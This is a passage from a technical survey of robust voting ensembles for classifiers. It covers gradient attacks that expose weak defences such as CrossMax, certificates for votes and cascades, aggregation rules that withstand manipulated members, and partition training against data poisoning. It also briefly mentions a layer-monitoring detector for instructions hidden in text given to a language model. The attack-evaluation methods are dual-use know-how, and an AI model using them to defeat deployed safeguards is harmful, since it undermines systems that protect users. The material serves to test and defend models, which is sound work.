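| 3 | 2, 9, 0 | −7, 0, −9 | −7, 0, −6 |
| Median | | | 0, −1, −2 |

Averaging the raw scores makes B the winner, by 5.0 to 3.7. CrossMax chooses A, as its designers intended. But A's final score stays at exactly 0 as long as members 1 and 2 rank A first, so its gradient gives an attacker no signal about how to weaken A. C's final score is member 1's −5 minus member 2's −3. Following its gradient therefore raises C's score in member 1 and lowers it in member 2, although an attacker who wants C to win needs to raise it in both.

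Fort and Lakshminarayanan used two gradient-based attacks to test the rule on ten separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 4/255, the plain median's robust accuracy was 4%. Adding only the first subtraction left it at 4%, only the second reduced it to 0%, and both in the stated order raised it to 22%.

The jump from 4% to 22% should have looked suspicious. If more than half the members rank the same class first, that class wins after the first subtraction, and barring exact ties, the second subtraction cannot change the winner. The gain must therefore come either from inputs on which no class had a majority or from a less effective attack. Testing CrossMax on the altered images that defeated the simpler rule would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

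The headline results come from a different kind of group, made up of the layers of a single network, each with its own small classifier. The network receives noisy copies of the image at four resolutions. Combining three such networks gave robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without training on altered images. The test used AutoAttack, a standard series of attacks with fixed settings, in its version for randomized systems.

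### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the released code and attacked them within the usual limit of 8/255. AutoAttack gave robust accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9%, in line with the results in the code's repository. They then built up their own attack step by step:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
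|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy that averages | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average in the attacker's copy, altered the images to make that copy misclassify them, and then tested them on the real system. Robust accuracy fell by another 21 points on CIFAR-10. If CrossMax had been the source of the robustness, these images should have been less effective than images made with full access to CrossMax. That they were more effective is strong evidence that the direct attack failed for lack of a useful gradient.

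CrossMax explains only part of the overestimate. The system's random noise also obscured the gradient, and the later rows show what it took to remove that effect. Removing the noise made the surface that the attack had to search much smoother, but left a pronounced local minimum where a search could get stuck.

The figures come from 100 images, with ten runs for each attack because the system's answers vary. Sampling alone gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points at 10.9% and 5 points at 61.8%. The sample is large enough to establish a fall of 51 points but too small to rank two similar defences.

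The first version of the critique wrongly reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit in each round from the previous round's output. By the fourth round, the total change had reached about 30.5/255, and it could in principle reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the bug and withdrew the near-zero figure. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which is a good precaution for any such test.

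Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 layers. This is consistent with the 13.6% because the models differ, and a better attack could lower both figures further. His other objection is that some successful alterations change what the picture looks like. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. Two pictures with a short list of possible answers are too little evidence to tell how common this is. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their alterations were interpretable and others were not.

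AutoAttack is generally a reasonable test. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) applied 17 attacks to the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences and found robust accuracy less than one point below the AutoAttack figure. For the CrossMax system, however, the AutoAttack figure was 51 points too high. A high AutoAttack score is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness when the voting rule sorts, counts or adds randomness.

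Earlier ensemble defences had similar problems. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. The thirteen included an ensemble trained for diversity, an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision, and a network made discontinuous by keeping only the k largest values in each layer. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) still described most ensemble defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

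Some evaluations use attacks that don't target the vote. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) used a Borda count over the rankings from a network's last five layers. It tested the count on PGD-altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, selecting images that fooled the original network's final output. The original network therefore classified none of them correctly, while the Borda count classified 48% correctly. For the Borda count, these were transfer attacks. Tiwari and colleagues also used attacks without gradients and concluded that their defence did not mask gradients, but those images were again selected for fooling the original output. These results therefore don't measure the Borda count's robust accuracy against an attacker who targets the count.

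### What a proof can guarantee

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, rules out every attack within its stated limit. A member has a certificate at input x if a sound proof shows that it predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of x. If more than half the members have certificates for class A at x, they all still vote for A at every input within ε of x, so A wins the plurality vote there.

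Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove a more general condition that also covers weighted votes. Let $c_k$ be the total weight of members with certificates for class k, and u the weight of all members without certificates. The prediction A is safe if

$$c_A > u + c_k \quad \text{for every other class } k$$

The right side is the worst case, in which every member without a certificate switches to the same rival. With seven equal members, three certificates for A are enough if three other members have certificates for three different classes and the last has none, because a rival can then get at most two votes.

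The condition does not apply to averaging. Suppose two members have certificates for A but give it a probability of only 0.51 at some altered input, while a third, without a certificate, gives B a probability of 1. Plurality still chooses A, but averaging chooses B, with a mean probability of 0.66. Certifying an average requires limits on how much the members' probabilities can change.

When members' predictions are certified up to different distances, sorting those distances gives the vote's guarantee. Suppose five members agree and their predictions are safe up to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 units of change. Any change smaller than 3 units can change at most two of the predictions, so the vote is safe up to the third-smallest distance. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses this argument for AEGIS, a detector of malicious instructions hidden in text, whose members monitor different layers of a language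 model. The certified distances apply to the model's internal activations, so they do not directly measure how much of the text an attacker can change without changing the vote.

*CEAR* (2026) compares two rules for combining models in certified groups that use randomised smoothing. This method runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and gives a probabilistic guarantee. One rule takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the models' outputs, and the other takes a robust weighted combination. On MNIST digit images, the geometric median works best at small certified distances, where the models are confident, and the weighted rule does relatively better at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median loses its advantage at a smaller distance, and on a third dataset the weighted rule is better almost throughout. These results give no general reason to prefer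 either rule.

### Why a cascade can lose the guarantee

A cascade consults the members in a fixed order and returns the first prediction that comes with a certificate. If no member has one, it returns the last member's prediction. Earlier work treated the cascade's answer as certified whenever any member had a certificate. This is a mistake, even when every member's certificate is correct.

Suppose that at x the first member has no certificate and the second has one for A. The cascade outputs A and reports it as certified. At a nearby x′, the first member has a certificate for B, so the cascade outputs B. The second member still predicts A there, as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade no longer uses its prediction. The first member must also predict B at x, since x lies within the distance that its certificate at x′ covers. The cascade discards that prediction because it has no certificate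 at x, whereas a vote would count it as a possible vote for B.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this weakness and ran it against published cascades. In one MNIST setting, a cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 96.3%, but its accuracy under attack was 11.2%. The best single member had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%. The failures were much less frequent on CIFAR-10, where the attack broke between 3% and 18% of the supposedly certified correct predictions.

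Mangal and colleagues say the attacked cascade was almost always less robust than the best member's certificates guarantee, but their results show this in seven of 15 settings. In all seven CIFAR-10 settings, the cascade's accuracy under attack remained above the best member's certified accuracy. The false certificates are a proven flaw in every case, but the claim that cascading reduces robustness has good support only on MNIST.

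Voting repaired the proof without raising certified accuracy. The table shows four of the settings, with the attack limit for each:

| Members | Best member | Uniform vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for a cascade, 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.01% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for a cascade, 2/255 | 52.7% | 18.1% | 52.7% |
| MNIST, each trained on all the data, 0.1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
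| CIFAR-10, each trained on all the data, 2/255 | 46.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

In the first two rows, each member had trained on the inputs that earlier members could not certify. Their certificates hardly overlapped, so a uniform vote rarely had enough of them. The weights in the weighted vote were learned by maximising certified accuracy on labelled data, and one member usually got almost all the weight. Members trained on all the data had the opposite problem, because they had certificates for nearly the same inputs. Neither kind of vote certified more than the best member in any of the 23 settings. The weighted vote certified less than the best member in four of them, although Mangal and colleagues say that learning the weights prevents this.

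A uniform vote can in principle have higher certified accuracy than its members. In their example, each of three members has correct certificates on 50 of 100 inputs, and exactly two members cover each of 75 inputs. The vote then has a certified accuracy of 75%. It is an open question whether anyone can train members with such overlaps, and splitting the data among the members does not by itself produce them.

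### Testing a vote

Most deployed voting systems have no useful robustness certificate, so the operator has to test them by attacking them. The strongest test needs the member models' gradients. If the models stay with their owners, each owner can compute its own model's gradient and return it during the test. If the owners don't provide gradients, the operator can only use substitute models or repeated queries, and the result is weaker evidence of robustness against an attacker with inside access.

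The first step is to replace the voting rule with a smooth one. Averaging the members' raw scores is a sensible first choice when the rule is plurality, a median or a trimmed mean. The attacker can alter images against a copy of the ensemble that uses averaging, as Zhang and colleagues did, or keep the real rule for predictions and use the smooth one only for gradients. An attack counts as successful only if the ensemble fails under the real rule.

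The attack should also work on all the relevant members at once. For a chosen wrong class, let $m_i(x')$ be member i's raw score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. One suitable loss to minimise is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(m_i(x'),\, -\kappa\right)$$

where κ is a small positive number. Once a member favours the wrong class by κ, it drops out of the sum and the attack turns to the others. This loss still spends effort on members that may be too hard to fool. In a five-member plurality vote, three wrong votes for one class are enough, so the operator can also attack each of the ten possible groups of three.

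If the system adds noise or consults a random selection of members, a single gradient may be misleading. An attack can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step. In the CrossMax test, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws. An attack of 400 steps with 100 draws each still takes 40,000 gradient computations per member for each image, so small test samples are hard to avoid.

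Before trusting a high score, the operator should try the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe how to construct one:

1. Take a test image and generate random variants, some well inside the permitted distance and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the network's earlier layers and train a new final layer that gives the inner variants one label and the outer variants another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
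3. Run the original attack on the modified network. An altered input certainly exists, so failing to find one means that the attack is too weak.
4. Try a similar number of random changes. If they succeed as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The original CrossMax evaluation passed on only 60% of images. To adapt the test to a vote, the operator can retrain every member's final layer on the same variants, keep the voting rule, and confirm that the outer variants change the combined prediction.

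Some signs that an attack is too weak can be checked without building a new one. Robust accuracy should never rise when the attack limit increases, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed under the larger one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports irregular results of this kind for one network. Robust accuracy should also fall to about zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. An attack that uses no gradients is also worth adding, provided it queries the complete voting system.

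The operator should count an image as robust only if the ensemble classifies it correctly under every attack, and report the result as an upper limit on robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy worked against all thirteen defences, so the operator should design a new attack when the voting rule changes, even if the members stay the same.

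## Limiting the harm from manipulated members

An attacker who controls a member can make it report any prediction without altering any input. Whether this changes the combined prediction depends on how many members the attacker controls, how much the honest members agree, and which rule combines the predictions.

### How many members an attacker needs

Let A be the class that would win if every member were honest. Under plurality, each manipulated member can shorten A's lead by two votes by switching its vote from A to the runner-up. Certified accuracy therefore requires a lead of more than 2f, where f is the number of manipulated members, because a lead of exactly 2f could become a tie. A member that stops answering shortens the lead by only one vote, so f silent members cannot overturn a lead of more than f.

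The operator sees only the received votes, up to f of which may be false. Replacing the false votes with honest ones would change the winner's lead by at most 2f, so if the received lead is more than 2f, manipulation did not change the result. A received lead of more than f gives the weaker guarantee that the winner also leads among the honest members, since at most f of its votes are false. With 17 members, two classes and up to four manipulated members, the winner needs 13 votes for the stronger guarantee and 11 for the weaker one.

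Under averaging, the attacker's power also depends on the members' confidence. Let $d_i$ be the probability that member i honestly gives A, minus the probability it gives B. A manipulated member helps B most by reporting 1 for B and 0 for everything else. Its contribution to A's lead then changes from $d_i$ to −1, which costs A $1 + d_i$. A is safe against any f manipulated members if, for every rival B,

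$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \;>\; \text{the sum of the } f \text{ largest values of } (1 + d_i)$$

Neither plurality nor averaging is always safer. Consider two groups of five members, each reporting probabilities for A, B and C. In the cautious group, all five report (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). In the split group, three report (0.90, 0.10, 0) and two report (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). A has all five votes in the cautious group, so an attacker needs three members to change the result under plurality, but only one under averaging. A's total lead over B is 0.50, and one manipulated member can reduce it by 1.10, so that B wins by an average of 0.52 to 0.40.

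In the split group, A leads by three votes to two, and one switched vote reverses the result. Averaging withstands one manipulated member here, because A's lead adds up to 2.30 and one member can take away at most 1.80. Two members can take away 3.60. The same calculation for the other rules gives these numbers:

| Rule | Members needed, cautious group | Members needed, split group |
|---|---|---|
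| Plurality | 3 | 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | 1 |
| Averaging | 1 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 2 | 1 |
| Average of raw scores without a limit | 1 | 1 |

The trimmed mean is the only rule in the table that withstands one manipulated member in both groups. One such member can still change its result when the honest members are closer to a tie. Averaging raw scores is the worst choice because the attacker can always send a score large enough to win.

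Confidence weighting lets each member set the size of its own vote, and an attacker will always claim a confidence of 1. With ten classes, an honest member may give its top class a probability of only 0.25, so its vote counts for a quarter of the attacker's. The operator cannot check a stated confidence on a single input. Confidence weighting can be safer than plurality if the members that favour class A are certain and the others are not, but an operator cannot rely on that. When the operator sets the weights, the same counting applies with weights in place of votes, and capturing one heavily weighted member may be enough to change the result.

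### A nearly correct average can still pick the wrong class

Statisticians developed the median and trimmed mean to estimate an average when some of the data are false. Dhasade and colleagues show that a good estimate of the average can still lead to the wrong class. Their threat model allows up to f members to send arbitrary probability vectors. The manipulated members can coordinate, and in the stronger attacks they also know the aggregation rule.

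Their example has three honest members. With one choice of numbers, the members report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.50, 0.47, 0.03), so the true average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and A wins. A robust rule might instead return (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), which is only 0.014 from the true average but picks B. Other choices make this distance arbitrarily small, so an error of any size can change the winner if the margin is small enough.

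Dhasade and colleagues therefore compare the margin with the members' dispersion. For each class, take the standard deviation of the n honest probabilities, and let σ be the largest of these values. They prove that the trimmed mean picks the same class as the honest average, whatever f members report, if

$$\text{margin} > 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)\sigma, \qquad \kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

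The first square root limits how far the trimmed mean can be from the average of the n − f unmanipulated members. The second limits how far that average can be from the average all n members would have had without manipulation. The factor 2 is needed because the estimate for A can be too low while the estimate for B is too high.

With 17 members and one of them manipulated, κ is 0.43 and the square roots are 0.67 and 0.25, so the margin must exceed 1.85σ. With four manipulated members, κ is 3.85 and the square roots are 2.24 and 0.55, so the margin must exceed 5.6σ.

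This condition is demanding. Suppose 16 members report (0.90, 0.10) for two classes and one reports (0.10, 0.90). The margin is 0.71 and σ is 0.19, a ratio of 3.75. The theorem guarantees the result against two manipulated members but not three, although a plurality vote would be safe against seven because of its 15-vote lead.

A direct calculation gives a better guarantee for the trimmed mean. The most damaging manipulation replaces the f highest probabilities for A with zeros. The rule then drops those zeros and the f highest remaining values, so A's score is the average of its n − 2f lowest honest values. By the same reasoning, B's score is at most the average of its n − 2f highest honest values. If A's lowest possible score is higher than every rival's highest possible score, f manipulated members cannot change the result. In the example with f = 4, A scores at least 0.81 and B at most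 0.19, so A still wins.

Both tests require every member's honest output. An operator can run them on test data collected while the members were trustworthy, but not on a live query, where some members' outputs may already be false.

Dhasade and colleagues tested the theorem by varying how unevenly they divided the training data. The trimmed mean's error fell as the ratio of margin to dispersion rose. This supports using the ratio, but provides little evidence about whether the constants in the bound are realistic.

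### Medians and trimmed means under attack

In the main experiment, 17 members trained on uneven shares of the data, and four of them were manipulated. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four of the six attacks, averaged over five runs. In the attack with reversed scores (logit flipping), each manipulated member negates and doubles its scores. In the next two attacks, each manipulated member gives a probability of 1 either to the class that the group considers least likely or to the group's most likely wrong class. The fourth attack, the gradient search, adjusts the four false vectors step by step to do the most damage.

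| Rule | Reversed scores | Least likely class | Most likely wrong class | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 65.4% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 24.6% |
| Median | 56.7% | 53.8% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.3% | 62.5% | 44.8% | 27.2% |
| DeepSet-TM | 67.6% | 61.0% | 51.4% | 48.2% |

Dhasade and colleagues designed DeepSet-TM, a learned aggregator, for this problem. The gradient search was the most damaging attack against each of the four rules. Under that attack, the median and trimmed mean were about three points above plain averaging, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (about five points), so the experiment doesn't show that either rule helps much in the worst case.

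Under the mildest attack, the median was nearly nine points less accurate than averaging. On CIFAR-100, this gap grew from 7.6 points when the data was divided most evenly to 20.5 points when it was divided most unevenly.

Uneven data cause this problem because only a minority of members may predict a given class accurately. Suppose that, for one input, four of 17 members give the right class a probability of 0.90 and a certain wrong class 0.05. The other 13 give the right class 0.20 and the wrong class 0.30. Averaging picks the right class, by 0.36 to 0.24. A trimmed mean with f = 4 drops the four 0.90 values and picks the wrong class, by 0.30 to 0.20. The median also picks the wrong class.

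Uneven data also reduced accuracy in the worst case. In the next table, a lower Dirichlet parameter means a more uneven division.

| Dirichlet parameter | Manipulated members | Averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 13.6% | 14.1% | 16.4% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 48.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 35.8% | 36.5% | 38.3% | 53.9% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33.5% | 36.9% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

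One result in the first of these tables is hard to explain. Under averaging, a given set of manipulated members does the most damage by putting a probability of 1 on the wrong class with the most support from the other members. The attack on the most likely wrong class does almost exactly that, yet it left accuracy at 42.7%, while the gradient search left it at only 24.6%. The two attacks may have differed in something else, such as which members they controlled.

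### DeepSet-TM

A neural network can learn which combinations of reports to trust, but an attacker might control any of the members. If the network treats its inputs as an ordered list, training has to cover every set of manipulated members in every order. With up to four manipulated members out of 17, that is more than 61,000 arrangements. DeepSet, an existing network design, gives the same output regardless of input order, so training has to cover only 3,213 sets. Dhasade and colleagues sampled 300 sets for each training step.

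The aggregator works as follows:

1. A small network, the same one for every member, converts each probability vector into a list of internal numbers.
2. The server averages these lists over the members, entry by entry.
3. A second small network converts the average into probabilities for the classes.
4. During training, the server uses labelled data, picks up to f members at random and replaces their reports with false ones. It adjusts these over 50 gradient steps to make the aggregator fail.
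5. It repeats this for other random sets of members, keeps the most damaging result and updates both networks so that they classify the input correctly anyway.
6. Once training is complete, the server replaces the average in step 2 with a trimmed mean. The "TM" in the name refers to this change.

The server used 10% of the original training data for this. Training against false reports took almost an hour and a half on CIFAR-10, compared with about a minute without them. It also lowered accuracy somewhat when there was no manipulation. DeepSet-TM scored 70.5% in that case, compared with 74.1% for an earlier learned method that was much less robust.

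Most of the benefit may come from trimming. With the most uneven division of CIFAR-100, and excluding the gradient search, a plain DeepSet had a worst-case accuracy of 30.8%. Trimming alone raised it to 55.0%, training against false reports alone to 54.1%, and both together to 56.7%. An operator who already has a DeepSet aggregator could therefore get nearly all of this improvement by adding trimming, without the heavy computation of training against false reports.

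In a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, Dhasade and colleagues report improvements of 4.7 to 22.2 points over existing robust rules. These figures depend heavily on the gradient search, which closely resembles the attack that DeepSet-TM trained against. Without the gradient search, DeepSet-TM's lead over the best simple rule shrinks to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic.

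The gradient search also seems to have missed strong attacks on DeepSet-TM. On AG-News, accuracy was 83.2% under the attack it found, but 77.5% under an attack that put a probability of 1 on the class least similar to the predicted one. The search could have produced those same vectors, so it should have done at least as much damage. Dhasade and colleagues increased the number of search steps from 50 to 150 and found almost no change. They attribute this to the restriction to probability vectors, but a search that was stuck would produce the same result.

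It would also be worth testing every combination in which each manipulated member assigns a probability of 1 to one class. With four classes and four manipulated members, there are only 35 such combinations for each set of members, because order doesn't matter. Until someone runs this test, DeepSet-TM's worst-case figures are upper limits.

### Where plurality stands

Dhasade and colleagues used majority voting in a defence called randomized ablation, but did not test a plurality vote among the members. Randomized ablation discards f randomly chosen members, aggregates the rest, repeats this 100 times and takes the most common result. Combined with the trimmed mean on CIFAR-100, and without the gradient search, it raised worst-case accuracy only from 49.6% to 49.9%.

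An operator can fill this gap without running any attack. Plurality's certified accuracy against f manipulated members is the share of labelled test inputs that the vote gets right with a lead of more than 2f when all members are honest. The operator can calculate comparable figures for averaging and the trimmed mean from the same data, using the conditions given earlier.

Guo and Kong (2025) tested majority voting in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. They trained 100 honest models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and asked each a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a cat. Then they added manipulated members that always contradicted the honest majority. Majority voting kept an accuracy of about 96%, while a rule that followed one randomly chosen model did worse as the number of manipulated members rose. This was an easy test for majority voting because each honest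 model had seen a random 40% of the same images, and most of these models were right.

Guo and Kong's theory covers a harder case, in which k of the n members are manipulated and can coordinate their reports using the correct answer. The honest members all have the same error rates, but their mistakes can coincide in the most damaging way possible. The rule returns a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance from the truth, so answering 0.8 when the truth is "yes" gives a loss of 0.2. They prove that if the manipulated share is small enough, no rule has lower worst-case regret than the trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports. Regret is the extra loss compared with an ideal aggregator built with knowledge of how the honest members' errors are related.

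The size of the loss follows from simple counting. If honest members have an error rate e, they make e(n − k) wrong reports on average. The attacker adds k more, and trimming removes k from each side, which leaves

$$\text{loss} = \frac{e(n-k)}{n-2k}$$

With 17 members, four of them manipulated, and an honest error rate of 10%, the loss is 14.4%. When the loss reaches 50%, the rule is no better than a constant guess. If the two answers are equally common and honest members are equally accurate on both, this happens when 44% of members are manipulated if the honest ones are 90% accurate, but when only 17% are manipulated if the honest ones are 60% accurate.

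The operator also has to choose k. Guo and Kong give a formula for the cost of a wrong choice, but it has a sign error, since it gives a negative loss for these 17 members with no trimming at all. Repeating the calculation gives the following worst-case losses when four members are really manipulated:

| Reports dropped from each side | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 31.2% |
| 2 | 25.4% |
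| 4 | 14.4% |
| 6 | 18.6% |
| 8 (majority vote) | 26.0% |

In this example, dropping two reports too many does less harm than dropping two too few. The majority vote appears in the last row because, when 17 yes-or-no reports are sorted, dropping eight from each end leaves only the middle one, which always agrees with the majority.

The theorem does not make the trimmed mean the better choice for most classification tasks. If the honest members' errors are independent, the majority vote in this example is wrong on 0.6% of inputs, while the trimmed mean's loss stays at 14.4%. Rounding the trimmed mean to the nearer answer would remove the difference, because with yes-or-no reports the trimmed mean is above one half exactly when the majority votes yes. Guo and Kong's result is useful mainly when the operator needs a cautious probability and suspects that the honest members share weaknesses.

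### Methods that assume more about the attacker

The rules described so far assume only a limit on how many members an attacker controls, while other methods make further assumptions. *SPOCC* (Albardan, Klein and Colot, 2019) uses labelled data to learn how reliable each member's predictions are. *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference* (Shicht and Cassuto, 2025) uses a batch of predictions to look for one faulty member. *Consensus learning* (Magureanu and Usher, 2024) has the members reach agreement among themselves, so an attacker has no central server to corrupt.

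| Method | Number of manipulated members | Their identity and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality with a lead above 2f | Up to f | Unknown, may change with each query, any behaviour |
| Trimmed mean, DeepSet-TM | Up to f, fewer than half | Unknown, may change with each query, any behaviour |
| SPOCC | No stated limit | Same behaviour as on the labelled data |
| Batch detection | One | Unknown but the same for the whole batch, reverses labels at random |
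| Consensus learning | At most the number of votes that makes a member change its answer | Unknown, always sends the wrong class |

In SPOCC, the server builds a confusion matrix for each member, which counts how often the member predicted each class when each class was correct. The server uses this matrix to work out how likely each class is, given the member's prediction. With two classes, a member that is wrong on 90% of inputs is therefore as useful as one that is right on 90%, because the server can reverse its answers.

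Multiplying such probabilities across members would be valid only if the members' errors were independent. Albardan and colleagues instead convert the probabilities to a scale on which 1 means no evidence against a class and 0 rules it out. They then choose the method of combining these values that is most accurate on the labelled data.

A member no better than guessing provably has no influence on the result, and neither does an exact copy of another member. A member that does worse than guessing has the same effect as some member that does better than guessing. Some of these guarantees hold only in the limit of a large labelled dataset. Ignoring exact copies would stop three identical members from outvoting a better one, but the guarantee doesn't cover members that merely make similar mistakes, which are much more common.

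As with weights set from a test, none of these guarantees covers a member that behaves differently afterwards.

**Batch detection.** Shicht and Cassuto consider members that answer yes or no, where one member's answers are reversed at random with probability ε. Their simplest detector compares each member's answers with the majority of the others over the whole batch and flags the member that disagrees most often. It needs no earlier data.

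A second detector uses the rate $p_{ij}$ at which members i and j agree when both work properly. If one of them is faulty, the rate falls to $p_{ij} - \varepsilon(2p_{ij} - 1)$, so dividing the observed fall by $2p_{ij} - 1$ gives an estimate of ε for that pair. A member's score is the average of these estimates over all its pairs. The faulty member's score is about ε, while a healthy member's is only ε/(n − 1), because just one of its pairs includes the faulty member.

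Detection works better when the members are accurate. If two members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they agree on 58% of inputs. A fault that reverses 30% of one member's answers lowers agreement to 53%, a drop not much larger than the 3.5 points of chance variation in a batch of 200 inputs. If the members are 90% accurate, the same fault lowers agreement from 82% to 63%, which is easy to notice.

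Shicht and Cassuto trained groups of four networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and removed the member flagged as faulty before voting. When the fault was frequent, this was nearly as accurate as removing the member known to be faulty. Without detection, accuracy fell steadily as the fault became more frequent.

Both detectors always flag a member as faulty, even when every member is healthy. Removing a healthy member from a group of four may not reduce accuracy, because three independent, equally accurate members are as accurate as four with ties broken at random. With five members that are each 70% accurate, removing a healthy one lowers accuracy from 83.7% to 78.4%. A third detector avoids this by flagging a member only if its answers are sufficiently unlikely for a healthy one. The operator then has to choose the threshold, and a less strict one misses fewer faults but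 flags more healthy members.

These detectors are better at catching broken equipment or noisy connections than a deliberate attacker. A member that gives false predictions on two important inputs out of 200 will hardly change its agreement rates. With uneven data, the simplest detector may also flag an honest specialist, because the member that disagrees most could be the only one that can recognize the class.

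In the version of **consensus learning** that Magureanu and Usher analyse, each member starts with its own prediction for a two-class problem, then collects the predictions of a random sample of other members. If enough of the sample, for instance seven out of ten, predict the same class, the member adopts that class. The members repeat this for many rounds until they all predict the same class. This procedure, called Slush, comes from blockchain software.

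Magureanu and Usher prove that when all members are honest, independent and equally accurate, with an accuracy above 50%, Slush is at least as accurate as a single member, and a central majority vote is at least as accurate as Slush. Removing the server therefore does not improve accuracy in this setting. However, they find that Slush can be more accurate than an equal vote when the members' accuracies differ enough.

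For a large group with samples of size s and t matching answers needed for a change, they give a lower limit on accuracy:

$$1 - e^{-2s\left(\frac{t}{s} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

Setting t to seven out of ten gives a limit of only 55%, though the true accuracy should be considerably higher. The limit improves as t rises, but Magureanu and Usher cite work suggesting that values closer to half the sample protect better against manipulated members.

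Their analysis of manipulation covers at most t manipulated members. With 61 members and a threshold of seven out of ten, that allows at most seven, or 11%. The analysis also assumes that these members always send the wrong class. Without a server, a manipulated member could give different answers to different members. Magureanu and Usher acknowledge earlier work in which attackers who know the state of the whole network can prevent agreement indefinitely.

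## Guaranteeing a prediction when training data or clients are poisoned

An attacker may be able to change the vote without controlling any member. If members are trained on data that outsiders can add to, such as images collected from the web, a few planted examples can cause an honest member to predict wrongly. Several defences organise the training so that each planted example can affect only a limited number of members. They can then use the winner's lead to calculate a certificate, which is a number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter the prediction.

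### One training example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives each training example to exactly one of k members. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number, determines which member gets it. For images, the member's number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k.

The rule that assigns examples to members must depend only on the example itself. If the trainer instead assigned examples in order, the first to member 1, the second to member 2 and so on, inserting one example at the front would shift every later example to the next member and change all k training sets. With the hash, the same insertion changes only one training set.

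Training also has to be repeatable, because the proof assumes that a member whose data did not change will vote as before. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each member's examples before training and fix its random seed. They use a different seed for each member, which makes the members' predictions less correlated.

Call the insertion or removal of one example an edit. Each edit changes at most one vote so, like a manipulated member, it can shorten the lead by at most two. If class c wins with $n_c$ votes, the certificate is

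$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the formula adds one vote to any rival that would win a tie. If 30 of 50 members vote for class 3 and 16 vote for class 5, the certificate is 7, because switching seven votes from class 3 to class 5 produces a tie at 23, which class 3 wins. If the 16 votes had gone to class 1 instead, class 1 would win that tie and the certificate would be 6. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash and can decide how every affected member votes.

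Replacing an image counts as two edits, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different member. A certificate of 7 therefore covers seven added images but only three replaced ones. Changing a label counts as one edit, because the pixel sum doesn't depend on the label and the example stays with the same member. The same certificate therefore covers seven changed labels.

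The theorem compares two training sets, either of which can be the clean one. An operator who suspects that the data already contain planted examples can therefore calculate the certificate from the current votes. If the attacker made no more edits than the certificate allows, clean data would have produced the same prediction.

### The cost of small training sets

Dividing the data among many members leaves each with very little. The table's last column shows the largest number of edits for which at least half the test images are both classified correctly and certified.

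| Dataset | Members | Images per member | Average member's accuracy | Vote's clean accuracy | Edits tolerated |
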